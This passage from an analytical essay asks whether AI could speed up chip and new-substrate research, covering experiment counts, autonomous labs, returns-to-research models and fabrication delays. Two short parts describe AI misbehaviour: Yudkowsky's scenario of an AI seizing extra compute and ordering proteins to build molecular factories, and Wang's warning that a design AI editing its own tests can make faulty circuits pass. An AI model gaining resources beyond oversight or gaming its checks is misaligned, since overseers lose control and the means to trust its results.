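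The same principle sets a minimum number of experiments. Suppose a manufacturing recipe has 20 unknown settings with two options each, and only one of the roughly one million combinations works. If all are equally likely, finding the right one takes 20 bits of information. A yes-or-no test with even odds supplies one bit, so 20 well-chosen tests could be enough. A test that succeeds only 1% of the time supplies an average of

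−0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits,

so it would take about 250 of them. A better experimenter can choose more informative tests, take richer measurements and get some of the bits from old data. The rest have to come from the material itself, unless a calculation can supply them.

### What calculation can replace

At the end of the essay, the people of Earth solve the aliens' version of protein folding by thought and simulation. They then get someone in the aliens' world to mix vials of proteins, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. This assumes the calculations are good enough for the first attempt to work.

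Exact quantum calculations quickly become impractical as the number of electrons grows. There are about 10²⁹ ways to distribute 50 electrons among 100 possible quantum states, and an exact description may need an amplitude for each. Approximate methods such as density functional theory usually handle hundreds or thousands of atoms, but a semiconductor's behaviour can depend on one foreign atom in a billion. The computation required by the standard form of density functional theory grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so going from a thousand atoms to a million takes a billion times as much. Machine learning can make larger simulations possible. In 2021, a supercomputer simulated 20 billion carbon atoms using forces learned from smaller quantum calculations. But such models reproduce the errors in the calculations they were trained on, and the simulations usually cover only a few billionths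 of a second.

Theory can predict some new superconductors but not others. In 2014 theorists predicted that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at around 200 kelvin under very high pressure, and the following year a German laboratory measured superconductivity in it at 203 kelvin. The theory of this type of superconductor dates from 1957 and works well. Researchers at IBM discovered a different type, based on copper oxides, in 1986 by trying out materials, and physicists still don't agree on how it works. A superhuman AI might find the missing theory, but until then it could not rely on calculation to find more superconductors of this second type.

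GNoME, the Google DeepMind system that predicted 380,000 stable crystals, depends on approximate calculations of this kind. A neural network estimates each proposed crystal's energy, density functional theory checks the promising ones, and the network trains on the results. Over several rounds, the share of proposals that passed the check rose from less than 6% to over 80%. But the check is itself a calculation of whether a perfect crystal at absolute zero has less energy than any mixture of competing compounds, and it doesn't show how to make the crystal. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. That is a tiny share of the total, but good evidence that many of the predictions are right.

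### The dispute over the A-Lab

In 2023, a group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported on the A-Lab, in which robots made predicted materials. The robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and scanned the products with X-rays. Software compared each scan with the pattern expected for the target, and if too little of the target had formed, the software proposed another recipe. The group said the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The lab made 355 attempts, about 21 a day, and just over a third produced the target.

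Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues re-examined the scans and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They judged that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which different metals share the same positions at random. In the predicted structures, each metal had its own positions.

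A short calculation shows why this matters. If two metals share positions equally and at random, the disorder lowers the free energy, which determines what forms at a given temperature, by

k × T × ln 2

per shared position. This is the same expression as Landauer's limit, since each position now holds one bit of randomness. In a furnace at 1,200 kelvin, it comes to 0.07 electronvolts. GNoME's typical error was 0.011 electronvolts per atom, so leaving out the disorder can easily matter more than the errors in the network's predictions.

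Ceder acknowledged that a person could have analysed the scans better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots worked quickly, but the laboratory's analysis did not reliably identify what they had made. A similar mistake about a new computing substrate could misdirect months of further work.

### Faster laboratories and fewer trials

Later autonomous laboratories have achieved more useful results, and some are much faster:

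| Laboratory | Task | Measured output |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 2023 | Making predicted crystals | 355 attempts in 17 days |
| MIT, 2025 | Finding a fuel-cell catalyst | Over 900 compositions and 3,500 tests in three months |
| North Carolina State University, 2025 | Making semiconductor nanocrystals | One measurement every half second |
| Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI, 2026 | Making proteins without living cells | 36,000 mixtures in six rounds |

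The MIT system, CRESt, found an eight-element catalyst that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The North Carolina team gained speed by changing the mixture continuously as it flowed through a narrow channel, so a ten-second reaction gave 20 measurements instead of one. In the Ginkgo project, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the experiments, robots carried them out, and the cost of making a test protein fell by 40%. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain, intended to make and test hundreds of materials a day.

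All four laboratories in the table worked on samples that robots can make quickly and in small amounts. A liquid reaction is over in seconds or hours. An experimental chip may need dozens of steps of coating, printing, etching and heating, so a single round can take weeks. The total time is roughly

number of successive rounds × time per round.

If a device takes 30 rounds of six weeks each, development lasts about three and a half years. With more robots, a laboratory can try more variants in each round, but it still has to wait for one round's results before planning the next. A superhuman AI would help mainly by reducing the number of rounds, and five rounds would take about seven months.

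Protein design shows how large that reduction can be. In 2022, researchers at the University of Washington designed small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target. They tested between 15,000 and 100,000 designs per target, and usually well under 1% worked. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed such proteins for 15 targets with little human help. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* gives overall success rates of 26.7% and 22.6%, with at least one working design for 14 of the targets. At those rates, a team would test about four designs on average to find one that works.

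Testing was still necessary, because the rates for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. The calculations also took a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that in one mode the models had up to 12,500 hours of H100 time in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout.

The improvement also relied on decades of earlier experiments. Claude used existing programs for protein folding and design. AlphaFold, the best-known folding program, learned from about 170,000 structures determined in laboratories. Yudkowsky's fictional scientists solved the same kind of problem with far less data. A new substrate might have no comparable data, and the AI would then have to make many of the measurements itself. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because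 experiments take time and new materials need specialised supply chains.

Some substrates would need much more experimentation than others. Two nanotubes from the same batch can behave differently, and the quality of a semiconductor film depends on how it was grown. Atoms of the same isotope are identical, and theorists can calculate many of their properties extremely accurately. An AI could therefore do more of the work on a neutral-atom computer by calculation, although the lasers and mirrors around the atoms are still imperfect. If it needed results quickly, it might choose a substrate with well-understood physics over one that could eventually be better.

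## Whether hardware research would speed itself up

If AI systems did all the thinking in chip research, every improvement in chips would provide more computing power for finding the next one. But the next improvement would probably be harder to find. Progress would speed up if the extra computing power more than made up for the added difficulty, and slow down if it fell short.

### Returns to research effort

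Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, weigh the two effects using the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is the total research effort to date, and 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people. If *r* is 3, doubling all the research ever done on chips makes them 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times better.

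Let R be the cumulative research input and A the quality of hardware, measured for example in FLOP per dollar. In suitable units,

A = R^r.

While people do the research, R grows as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, companies could set aside a fixed share of their chips to run AI researchers. Chips that are twice as good would then run twice as many, so the amount of research per year would be proportional to A:

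dR/dt = k × A = k × R^r,

where k is a constant. Dividing by R gives the growth rate of cumulative research:

k × R^(r − 1).

If r is above 1, this rate rises as research accumulates. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant. If r is below 1, the rate falls, so chips keep improving but each doubling takes longer than the last.

| r | Each doubling of cumulative research takes | Each doubling of hardware quality takes |
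|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the last | Twice as long as the last |
| 1 | The same time | The same time |
| 2 | Half as long | 0.71 times as long |
| 5 | A sixteenth as long | 0.57 times as long |

Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling of cumulative research takes four years. The next takes two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so the formula gives infinite progress after eight years. That is impossible, so the pattern must break before then. It might break because of the physical limits described above or because, as Chan and colleagues mention, researchers have to solve some problems one after another. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

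Davidson and his co-authors illustrate the idea with human population growth, because more people could produce more food and find better ways to farm. The population doubled from about 200 million in the year 0 to 400 million in 1100, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The acceleration has since ended, largely because richer people chose to have fewer children even though they could have fed more. A hardware loop could stop in a similar way if AI companies used their extra computing power to serve customers rather than to research chips.

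### Harder ideas and high returns

Chip research has become much harder over the past half-century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers, so the figure also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment.

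By their measure, research productivity has collapsed, because each researcher now adds an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. But r compares the growth in research with the growth in results. Their data run from 1971 to 2014, and a doubling every two years over that period makes 21.5 doublings, a factor of about three million. An 18-fold increase in research is only 4.2 doublings. If research grew at a steady pace, and had already been doing so for some time, the cumulative total also grew about 18-fold, which gives

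r ≈ 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5.

If r were only 1, research would have had to grow three-million-fold to keep Moore's law going. So r can stay far above 1 even as ideas get harder to find every year.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this comparison as the conventional test for a runaway loop, which a technology passes if its quality has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. Chips pass easily, but their improvement didn't become a runaway loop, because people did the research, and making chips millions of times better didn't produce millions of times as many engineers.

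Forethought gives the same figure for a different measure of quality, estimating that FLOP per dollar doubles about five times each time all hardware research inputs double. This agreement adds less support than two independent estimates would, because both describe the same industry over much the same period.

Both estimates could also be too high. Factories get better at making things as they make more of them, an effect known as Wright's law. In aircraft production, where engineers first noticed it, each doubling of the total number built cut the labour per aircraft by about 20%. The chip industry's output has grown hugely, so some of the fall in the cost of computing must have come from experience in production, but the estimates attribute all of it to research. Chip companies also benefited from research in laser physics and chemistry that they did not pay for. If that outside research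 grew faster than their own, the true r is lower.

### Thought without laboratories

An AI can supply thought, but it can't supply clean rooms, test wafers or time on an electron microscope. The figure of 5 is for doubling everything at once. Davidson and colleagues adjust it in several steps to estimate what more thought alone would do:

| Adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| All hardware research inputs | About 5 |
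| Counting only human thought, assumed to be 60% of the inputs | About 3 |
| Better chips also allow more capable AI models | About 6 |
| Easy improvements run out | About 4 |
| Silicon approaches its limits | Lower, but "comfortably above 1" |

Only the first figure comes from the history of chips. The doubling from 3 to 6 relies on an earlier estimate that training with twice as much compute makes a model at least twice as productive per FLOP. Without that doubling, the figure would be about 2 before the last adjustment.

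The 60% is an assumption too, and the result depends heavily on it. Economists often combine two inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function, which here would be

research per year = T^a × P^(1 − a),

where T is thought, P is physical inputs and *a* is the weight of thought, between 0 and 1. If a is 0.3, ten times as much thought doubles the amount of research (10^0.3 ≈ 2). If a is 0.15, it adds only about 40%.

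Now suppose that the laboratories stay as they are, so P is fixed, while thought grows in proportion to the quality of chips. Then T is proportional to R^r, and research per year is proportional to

R^(a × r).

This is the earlier formula with a × r in place of r, so progress accelerates only if a × r is above 1. If r = 5, a must be above 0.2. With a = 0.3, a × r is 1.5, and each doubling of cumulative research takes 71% as long as the last. With a = 0.15, a × r is 0.75, and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last.

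Nobody has measured *a* for chip research. If companies spend their research money sensibly, *a* should be close to the share that goes on thinking, mostly the salaries of engineers and scientists. That share is probably high for Nvidia's chip designers, who mainly need computers, and lower at TSMC, where developing a new process uses up wafers and ties up expensive machines. It could be lower still for a new substrate, since much of the work in the cases above was making and measuring samples.

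The other assumptions matter just as much. If better chips make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, thought grows with the square of A, and the condition becomes 2 × a × r > 1. Even with a = 0.15, the left side is then 1.5, and progress accelerates. But if r has fallen from 5 to 3, as it might when silicon nears its limits, the left side drops to 0.9 and the condition is no longer met.

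Laboratory capacity would also grow eventually. If thinking makes up 60% of research costs and AI makes it almost free, a company could raise the laboratories' share of the budget from 40% to nearly 100%, which would buy about 2.5 times as much equipment. This shift could happen only once, and further growth would need a larger budget.

### When more thought stops helping

With a Cobb-Douglas function, enough thought can make up for any shortage of equipment. The opposite assumption, strict complementarity, is that each experiment needs fixed amounts of thought and laboratory time, so more thought adds nothing once the laboratories are fully booked.

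If laboratories now stand idle for a fifth of the time while people decide what to try next, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise the amount of research by only 25%. At the growth rate in Bloom and colleagues' data, all the chip research ever done equals about 15 years of work at the current pace. With the extra 25%, doubling that total would take 12 years, and doubling it again would take another 24. Chips would still improve a great deal in the first 12 years if r stayed at 5. But progress would slow from then on, whatever the value of r, because better chips could no longer increase the pace of research.

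Between these extremes is the formula that Amdahl used for computers, with thought as the part of the work that speeds up. The table compares it with the Cobb-Douglas function, giving thought a weight of 0.3 in both:

| Increase in thought | Increase in research, Cobb-Douglas | Increase in research, Amdahl's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.23 times | 1.18 times |
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 1.37 times |
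| 1,000 times | 7.9 times | 1.43 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 63 times | 1.43 times |

The two formulas give almost the same answer when the amount of thought doubles, but differ by a factor of more than 40 when it grows a millionfold. The balance between researchers and equipment in the chip industry has probably never shifted far enough to show which formula is more accurate, so past data can't show what would happen if AI made thought vastly more abundant.

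These caps limit the number of experiments. AI could also learn more from each one, in the ways described above or by designing faster instruments.

### What computers already do in chip design

Computers already do most of the calculating in chip design. No team of people could place and wire billions of transistors by hand, and before companies send a new design to be manufactured, they run it on emulators, large machines that imitate the finished chip. One could argue that the feedback loop has been running for decades and that replacing the remaining human work would add little. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses chip design as an example of a feedback loop that never led to runaway progress.

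However, computers could do most of the calculations in hardware research without setting its pace. If a computer runs a billion steps in an hour and an engineer then takes a week to decide what to change, the engineer accounts for nearly all the time. By the same essay's rough arithmetic for AI research, automating half of the tasks is like having twice as many researchers, because people can concentrate on the other half. Automating 90% is like having ten times as many. At 100%, the number of people no longer matters and computing power sets the limit, so automating the last tenth of the work could matter more than automating the first nine tenths.

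But an AI that can do nearly everything might then be much less useful than one that can do everything. Forethought expects chip research to be harder to automate fully than AI software research, because the tasks are more varied and experts often pass specialised knowledge to apprentices outside the companies that train AI.

The figure of 5 also has a problem that follows from the sceptics' argument. It measures research in dollars, which leaves out that each research dollar bought more computing power as researchers' computers improved along with everyone else's. Suppose computing power has a weight of only 0.1 in chip research. FLOP per dollar doubled five times for every doubling of spending, so cheaper computing would have added half a doubling (0.1 × 5) to the real research input. The input would then have doubled 1.5 times rather than once, and r would be 5 / 1.5, or about 3.3. If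 thought has a weight of 0.3, a × r is then about 1.

### How software compares

Estimates of r for software are mostly lower than 5. Davidson and colleagues list several from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |
| Training of image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Automatic problem solvers | 3.5 |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three subfields of AI research in 2025 and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten, are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill also had to use a crude proxy for research labour, the number of people who had published papers in each field.

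These software figures can't be compared directly with the 5 for hardware, because they count only researchers, while the hardware figure also covers equipment. For thought alone, the hardware figure is 3 if thought has a weight of 0.6, and 1.5 if it has a weight of 0.3. At the lower weight, the figure for hardware is no higher than for software.

The software estimates may also be too high, because some of the gains, like the transformer's, may have depended on growing amounts of compute. With a fixed stock of chips, r could be lower. However, leaving out progress in areas such as post-training, the further training a model receives after learning to predict text, lowers the estimates.

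How fast progress speeds up depends on more than r. Chan and colleagues use a slightly more detailed model of software, in which the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to

A^(λ − β).

Here λ is the return to having more researchers work at the same time, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ / β. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half. A hardware loop with the same λ and β would take much longer to reach that speedup, because chips take far more than 4.5 months to double in quality.

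Advances in software and hardware would probably reinforce each other. AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if those tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better chips would ease that constraint by providing more compute.

### How likely acceleration is

Forethought puts the chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate on its own at roughly 65%, compared with 50% for the software loop and 75% for the two together. These percentages are judgments, and they assume that AI has taken over all the thinking and that nothing such as regulation or conflict gets in the way, so the actual chance of acceleration is lower.

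Software and hardware feedback loops can accelerate together even if neither would alone. If research in both fields doubles, software doubles r₁ times and hardware r₂ times, so effective compute, their product, doubles r₁ + r₂ times. If each r were 0.6, progress in either loop alone would slow down, but their combined r would be 1.2, above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration.

The 75% looks rather low, because if the two loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would already be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or about 82%. Davidson and colleagues explain that the loops tend to succeed or fail together. If greater intelligence doesn't help much with research, for instance because experiments are the bottleneck, both values of r will be low.

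Money can also strengthen the loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field helps others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. "Singularity" here means that quantities such as output become infinite in the model, which in reality could only mean growth so fast that some other limit takes over. The result suggests that the hardware loop could contribute to an explosion without passing the test alone or being anywhere near fully automated.

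Hardware research can keep speeding itself up only if it pays for itself. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The company saves $300,000 a year and takes more than 16 years to recover the $5 million, so the savings can't fund an accelerating programme of research. AI companies' revenue has grown quickly enough to pay for far more chips each year, but investors who expect future profits still fund much of their spending.

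All these models also have to translate computing power into research, and most do it by counting researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one is implausible for AI research. The same criticism applies to chip research, because if an AI can't explain why a device fails, running twice as many copies of it may not help. If so, better hardware would help mainly by letting developers train more capable AI, and each gain in capability could contribute more to research than a count of researchers would suggest.

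### Returns on a new substrate

Every estimate of r for hardware comes from an industry that was steadily refining silicon. Nearly every year of research made chips somewhat better, which in a fully automated loop would have provided more computing power for the next year's research. A new substrate adds no computing power until it beats silicon at something AI needs. IBM worked on a superconducting computer for more than a decade, and it never added to anyone's computing power. In the meantime, AI researchers working on such a project would have to get their extra compute from better software or better silicon.

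Once a new substrate was competitive, its r could be higher than silicon's, because the easy improvements would still be available. Silicon had decades of easy improvements, when making a transistor smaller also made it faster and cheaper. But r can only be measured from a record of improvement, and for most of the candidates described above that record consists of a few laboratory devices.

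## The delay between a new design and more computing power

In the growth equations above, a better chip speeds up research as soon as someone designs it. In practice, AI researchers would have to wait for a fab to make the chip and a data centre to switch it on. Chen and colleagues note that AI changes over months and hardware over years, so chip designers have to guess what kinds of models people will be running when the chips arrive.

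### From a design to an installed chip

Designing an AI chip takes roughly nine months to two years, judging by Jalapeño and the usual range for custom chips. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects, found that about half of a typical project goes to verification, or checking that the circuits do what they should.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes the kind of error that verification must catch. Data pass through a buffer, and a "ready" signal indicates to the sender whether the buffer has room for more. If that signal arrives too late for the chip's clock speed, an AI might fix the timing by delaying the signal by one clock cycle. The design still passes tests as long as the receiver keeps up. But when the receiver pauses, the signal reaches the sender a cycle late, and the sender transmits one more item than the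 buffer can hold.

Engineers look for such errors by running the design on emulators. Siemens (2026) announced in April that it and Nvidia had captured trillions of clock cycles of an unfinished design within days. A finished chip running at two gigahertz completes a trillion cycles in about eight minutes, so some errors appear only after the chip is made.

After tape-out, the fab spends a few weeks making the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Then it processes the wafers, the silicon discs on which it builds the chips. This takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to 2021 figures that Wang cites from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. An advanced chip has around 80 patterned layers, so each layer takes 1.2 to 1.75 days on average for coating, printing, etching, cleaning and waiting. Even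 simple chips take months. Apresyan (2026), in *FCFD status*, reports that physicists sent TSMC the design of a particle-detector chip on 12 April and expected the chips in mid-July, about 13 weeks later.

The same trade group estimates that packaging and testing add about six weeks. The memory has to be ready by then, and it takes longer to make than the processor. The market research firm TrendForce estimated in 2024 that high-bandwidth memory takes more than six months to go from bare wafer to finished stack, so customers have to order it before they know whether their processor works.

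Manufacturers also have to show that a new chip will last. In a standard test, they run samples for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at 125 °C. Heat speeds up many kinds of wear by a factor of

e^((E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)),

where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the wear depends on heat. With the usual assumption of 0.7 electronvolts for E and a normal temperature of 55 °C, the factor is 78, so 1,000 hours stand in for about nine years. For a new substrate, engineers would first have to find out what wears out and measure E.

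Finally, the chips must be installed in a data centre, and a new one usually takes between one and three years to build. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took only 122 days to build one with 100,000 Nvidia chips inside a disused factory in Memphis.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Design and verification | 9 months to 2 years |
| Making the masks | A few weeks |
| Processing the wafers | 14 to 20 weeks |
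| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks |
| Trying out and correcting the first chips | 3 months to a year |
| Installation in a finished data centre | Weeks to months |

The first packaged chips therefore arrive about half a year after tape-out. A new design normally needs at least two fabrication runs, one for samples and one for chips to sell, so the delay would be about a year even if an AI could design the chip instantly. Jalapeño's schedule allows 13 months from tape-out to first deployment.

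### How often the first version fails

Most chips need more than two trips. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief verification scientist, reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents working on chips for manufacture had a first version good enough for production (first-silicon success), down from 14.4% in 2024.

The 5% is about 16 people out of 320. The fall is probably still real, because Siemens recruited participants the same way both times, but the 2026 survey had particularly many respondents from processor and AI chip projects. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering, in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, that success had historically been around 30% and had dropped to 24% before falling to 14%. Comparisons with those earlier years are weaker because Siemens changed its recruitment method in 2024, so some of the drop from 24% to 14% may come from asking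 different people. Siemens also sells verification software, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

Foster does not think the data point to a single cause. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail when hardware and software interact under real conditions, even though all their parts pass their checks and the chips can start up their software in an emulator. Inexperience may also contribute. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in the 2024 data was especially sharp among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the big cloud companies.

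Projects also usually run late. In 2024, 75% were behind schedule, up from about two thirds historically, and most were late again in the 2026 survey. AI hasn't reversed either trend so far. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that 82.8% of participants used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their work.

A corrected version, or respin, repeats much of the manufacturing, though engineers can sometimes save time by changing only the wiring layers and reusing partly processed wafers. Suppose a respin takes five months, 95 projects in 100 need exactly one, and the rest need none. The average delay is then 4.75 months. If better checking reduced the 95 to 45, the average would fall to 2.25 months without any faster manufacturing. Avoiding mistakes may be the easiest way for an AI to shorten the physical part of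 the work by thinking.

### Why faster design need not mean faster delivery

Makers of design software advertise much larger gains than this. Wang lists a claim by Synopsys that AI agents produced checked circuit code up to 50 times faster, and one by Cadence that a five-week round of checks now takes less than a day. Both claims cover a single task under conditions the company chose and don't measure the time to deliver a chip.

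To show what such gains might do to a whole project, Wang divides it into stages and gives each a speedup. In this example, a 100-week project would take 68 weeks:

| Stage | Weeks now | Assumed speedup | Weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit design | 15 | 4 times | 3.8 |
| Verification and debugging | 35 | 2 times | 17.5 |
| Integration and physical checks | 20 | 1.25 times | 16.0 |
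| Fabrication, packaging and production tests | 20 | 1.03 times | 19.4 |
| Testing how the finished chip behaves | 10 | 1.2 times | 8.3 |
| Extra work to keep track of the checks | 0 | – | 3.0 |

The saving is 14% with less favourable assumptions and 50% with very favourable ones. Wang made up both the speedups and the division into stages, so none of these figures is a forecast. Amdahl's formula applies here too. Even if an AI did the first three stages instantly, the other 30 weeks would remain, so the project would be only 3.3 times faster.

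Faster design can even cause delays. An AI can generate more versions of a circuit than the simulators can run or the engineers can review, so good versions wait behind bad ones. An AI that is allowed to edit its own tests can also make a faulty circuit pass. Wang recommends keeping the tests and timing limits out of the designing AI's control, and measuring the time until someone accepts a change instead of until the AI writes the code.

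AI also helps in the fab, but not as much. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported calculating mask patterns 40 to 60 times faster, which shortens the preparation before wafers are processed but not the processing itself. According to an industry analysis Wang cites, AI also increased the throughput of some factory equipment by 3–5%. If the busiest machine in the fab isn't among those that improved, customers may not get their chips any sooner.

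### Processes, machines and factories

All these durations apply only to designs that an existing fab can make. Developing a new manufacturing process takes much longer. TSMC said in 2019 that it had started work on its 2-nanometre process, which uses a new kind of transistor, and volume production began at the end of 2025. TSMC introduces new processes more often than every six years because it develops several at once.

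A new lithography machine can take even longer. In 2018, Intel ordered the first of ASML's "High-NA" machines, which use larger mirrors to print finer details with EUV light. Parts of it arrived in Oregon at the end of 2023, and engineers finished assembling it in April 2024. Intel planned to start using the machines in manufacturing with a process due in about 2027. That is about nine years from order to planned use, even though the machines improved on a kind of light source and mirror that ASML already understood.

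Fabs have become slower to build in the United States. John VerWey found in a 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that construction took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took more than three and a half years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, opened 22 months after construction began and started production within another ten months.

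Forethought points out that the time to add capacity depends on how far back in the supply chain the shortage lies. Installing existing machines in an empty fab is fastest. If there aren't enough machines, ASML has to build more, and if ASML lacks mirrors, its supplier Zeiss may first need more equipment to polish them.

A new substrate might need every part of this chain at once, as well as design software that predicts how the new devices behave. The earlier technologies described above took between 2 and 33 years to go from working device to mass production. Substrates that can use existing silicon factories have a clear advantage. These factories already make many optical chips, and a film of molybdenum disulphide could in principle go on top of an ordinary silicon wafer. Molecular mechanical logic could use almost nothing the chip industry owns.

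### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky (1996) described the simplest version of the hardware loop in *Staring Into The Singularity*, an essay he announced that November. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985. The essay's opening lines, which Papworth (2005) reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, begin with the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose AI researchers as good as people take over the work, and they run on the chips they improve. After two years the chips are twice as fast, so the researchers think twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total is

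2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The tenth doubling would take a day and a half, and no number of further doublings would bring the total above four years.

If each doubling also requires a fixed year of manufacturing, ten doublings take 14 years, with 4 spent on thinking and 10 on manufacturing. The loop still saves time, since researchers who never got any faster would need 30 years. But however fast the researchers think, their speed ends up doubling only about once a year, and the total time no longer has a limit as doublings are added.

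Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) makes the missing assumption explicit. It assumes that robotics improves along with the chips, giving the researchers faster hands and instruments, and says that if physical work limits progress, the calculation should use the robots' rate of improvement. Yudkowsky did not think the scenario was realistic, but used it to contrast giving Intel's engineers better computers, which he expected to change little, with running the engineers themselves on chips 64 times as fast, which would speed everything up 64-fold.

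Defenders of a fast loop can reply that a mind working a thousand times faster would not keep making one small improvement a year. It could put several doublings into each generation or find ways to shorten the manufacturing. It could also continue designing while the fab was at work. Each of these changes shortens the 14 years considerably:

| Assumption | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| No manufacturing | 4.0 years |
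| One year of manufacturing per doubling | 14.0 years |
| The same, but manufacturing takes 20% less time with each generation | 8.5 years |
| Four generations bring 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings, with a year of manufacturing each | 8.9 years |
| One doubling per generation, with design continuing during manufacturing | 7.4 years |

In the case with four generations, the first takes three years, including the year in the fab. The next two doublings require four years of work, which the researchers finish in two because they now think twice as fast. By the last generation, they think 64 times as fast and finish eight years of work in about six weeks. This assumes they can make a 16-fold improvement in one step, without first testing smaller improvements.

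Designing new chips while earlier ones are still being manufactured requires even more confidence in the designs. When the researchers finished the tenth design, only the first four generations would have come back from the fab, so designs five to nine would still be untested. With today's rate of first-silicon success, some of those would almost certainly have faults, and later designs would inherit them. The time saved by faster thinking therefore depends mostly on how well the researchers can predict a chip's behaviour before it is made.

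*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) outlines how an AI could get more computing power without new chip factories. The AI first improves its own software or gets access to more existing chips. Once it is intelligent enough, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which then make faster processors. Yudkowsky's general point is that an intelligent agent looks for a way past an obstacle. The first step is plausible, because companies already rent out computing power and software can improve a great deal. The later steps would replace a slow but working industry with a kind of manufacturing that is still only a concept.

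### How new chips add up

One better chip makes little difference to a company that already has a million. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips, each providing one unit of compute, and fabs make 50 more a year. If the new ones are ten times better, total compute after a year is

100 + 50 × 10 = 600,

compared with 150 if the fabs had continued with the old design. A tenfold better chip has produced four times as much compute. After two years the totals are 1,100 and 200, a ratio of 5.5, and the ratio approaches 10 only when the old chips hardly matter.

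The first year would probably be worse than that, since production of a new chip starts slowly. If only 10 of the 50 chips had the new design, the total would be 240. Chips also rarely improve tenfold in one generation. If all 50 chips had the new design but it was only 1.5 times better, the total would be 175, or 17% more than with the old design.

The example understates the gain for companies that are growing quickly. The leading AI developers have increased their compute three- to fourfold a year, so most of their chips are always new. If the fabs made 200 chips in the year instead of 50, total compute would be 2,100 with the new design and 300 with the old one, a sevenfold difference.

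Better chips help even when there is no power for extra ones. If an old chip provides 1 unit of computing power and a new one provides 10 for the same electricity, an owner who can power only 100 chips can replace 50 old chips with new ones and get 550 units. With enough electricity to keep all 100 old chips running alongside the 50 new ones, the total would be only slightly higher, at 600.

### Lithography machines, memory and power

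ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It sold about 40 to 55 a year from 2022 to 2025 and had sold roughly 300 in total by the end of 2025, so doubling the number in use at that rate would take about six years. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, so ASML can expand only if its suppliers expand too. In the meantime, AI companies can get more chips quickly by outbidding phone and laptop makers for fab capacity, but only until AI has taken most of that capacity.

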